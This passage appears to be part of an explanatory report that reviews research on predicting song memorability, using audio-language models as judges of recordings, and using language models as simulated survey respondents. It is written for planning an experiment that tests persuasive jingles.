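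### Software that predicts memorable songs

A program that could identify persuasive songs would save a great deal of money, but existing programs predict other things. For *SongEval*, Yao, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected 2,399 songs, most of them AI-generated, and had four trained musicians rate each one. One of the five ratings was for memorability, or how easy the song would be to remember after one listen, but nobody took a memory test. The best program's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the musicians' ratings.

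A later competition used a harder set of songs, including some that experts found memorable but incoherent. *The ICASSP 2026 Automatic Song Aesthetics Evaluation Challenge* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports memorability scores of 0.58 for the SongEval program and 0.66 for the best entry. These scores combine several correlations with a measure of how well a program identifies the top songs, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.91. The programs often scored the best songs too low, which is a serious weakness for a campaign that wants to find the best of two hundred jingles.

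In *A Dataset and Baselines for Measuring and Predicting the Music Piece Memorability*, Tseng, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested memory directly by playing people 235 five-second instrumental clips and asking them to say when one repeated. The results were consistent across listeners, with an average correlation of 0.83 between the rankings from two random halves of the 163 participants. But the best program's predictions correlated at only 0.30 with the listeners' scores. The scores also count only correctly recognized repeats, not false alarms, so a clip that merely sounds familiar could rank too high. The experiment didn't test music with lyrics or whether people remembered the clips on another day.

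*APEX* (Husain and Herremans, 2026) describes a program trained on about 211,000 songs from Suno and Udio to predict their popularity. On other songs from the same services, its predictions had a correlation of about 0.35 with a score based on plays and 0.41 with one based on likes. Husain and Herremans also tested whether the program's scores could predict which of two AI-generated tracks a person preferred. The best method reached 0.64 overall, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but only 0.56 for tracks with vocals.

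The program also predicts memorability, but it was trained to do so on scores from SongEval, which is itself a program that predicts musicians' opinions.

### Audio models as judges

Some AI models can listen to a recording and answer questions about it, so an evaluator could ask one which of two jingles sounds more convincing. But the model might base its answer on the words. Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, tested this with pairs of recordings that had the same words but different emotions, such as anger and sadness. The model had to choose which of two replies suited the speaker's tone.

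When Google's Gemini 3 Pro was given one recording, it chose correctly 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it was given both recordings and had to match them to the replies, it was right 84% of the time. It could evidently detect the difference in tone, but mostly failed to use it without a direct comparison. Five people scored between 62% and 100% on the single-recording task.

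Models also judge poorly when they compare two recordings directly. Jeon, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *ParaPairAudioBench*, had five models judge which of two recordings better matched a description of the speaker's style, speed, emphasis, age or gender. The models averaged 32 percentage points below human listeners. They also rarely identified ties. When two recordings matched the requested style equally well or badly, the best model overall, Gemini 2.5 Flash, called it a tie 18% of the time, compared with 85% for people. Such a model would often pick a winner between two equally good jingles.

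*SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026) had more encouraging results when it compared an automatic judge with people on 416 pairs of spoken responses. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.90 in Chinese and 1.00 in English. This needn't conflict with the other studies, because a judge can make many mistakes on individual recordings and still produce the right ranking if the mistakes average out.

Before relying on an audio-language model to judge music, an evaluator could borrow a test from *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?* (2026). The researchers replaced a clip with another generated from the same prompt and compared the judge's score with experts' ratings of both clips. If the score depends on the audio, it should follow the rating of the clip the judge was given. Passing would show that a judge responds to the music, but experts' ratings of quality are very different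 from a listener's opinion of a toll.

### Simulated listeners

An evaluator could instead ask a language model to answer the survey as if it were a resident of the town. In *Pay What LLM Wants* (2025), models simulated 522 real people in an economics experiment that included a music performance, and got about half of the individual answers right. Describing the people in more detail may not help much. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) found that detailed descriptions produced almost the same preferences as generic ones, and that the gap between simulated and real preferences grew as the material became more complex.

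Simulated listeners may be particularly misleading about choruses because they seem to overreact to repetition. Moore and colleagues had language models play the person being persuaded. One persuader, GPT-5, made arguments, while another just repeated that the statement was true or false. An ordinary simulated person moved about 8 points further on a 0 to 100 scale in response to the repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. In one conversation about internet censorship, its agreement rose from 3 to 92 after repetition alone, while GPT-5's arguments barely changed it. Repetition can make a claim seem truer to real people, but a jump that large is hard to believe.

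The researchers built an improved simulator, which tracks several related beliefs and updates them after each message. Its beliefs changed less in response to repetition than to arguments. Another AI model rated its conversations about as humanlike as real ones (81 and 80 out of 100), compared with 65 for the ordinary simulator. But the two simulators matched real people's final beliefs almost equally well. All these comparisons used written conversations, so they don't show how well a simulator would predict the effect of a tune.

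The bridge experiment could help validate any of these substitutes by comparing a program's predictions with the measured effect of each song, but it would need more listeners per song. With 882 people per group and 20 songs, only about 44 people hear each song, so each estimate is uncertain by about 3 points, as much as the songs' true effects differ. Even perfect predictions would therefore have a correlation of only about 0.68 with the results.
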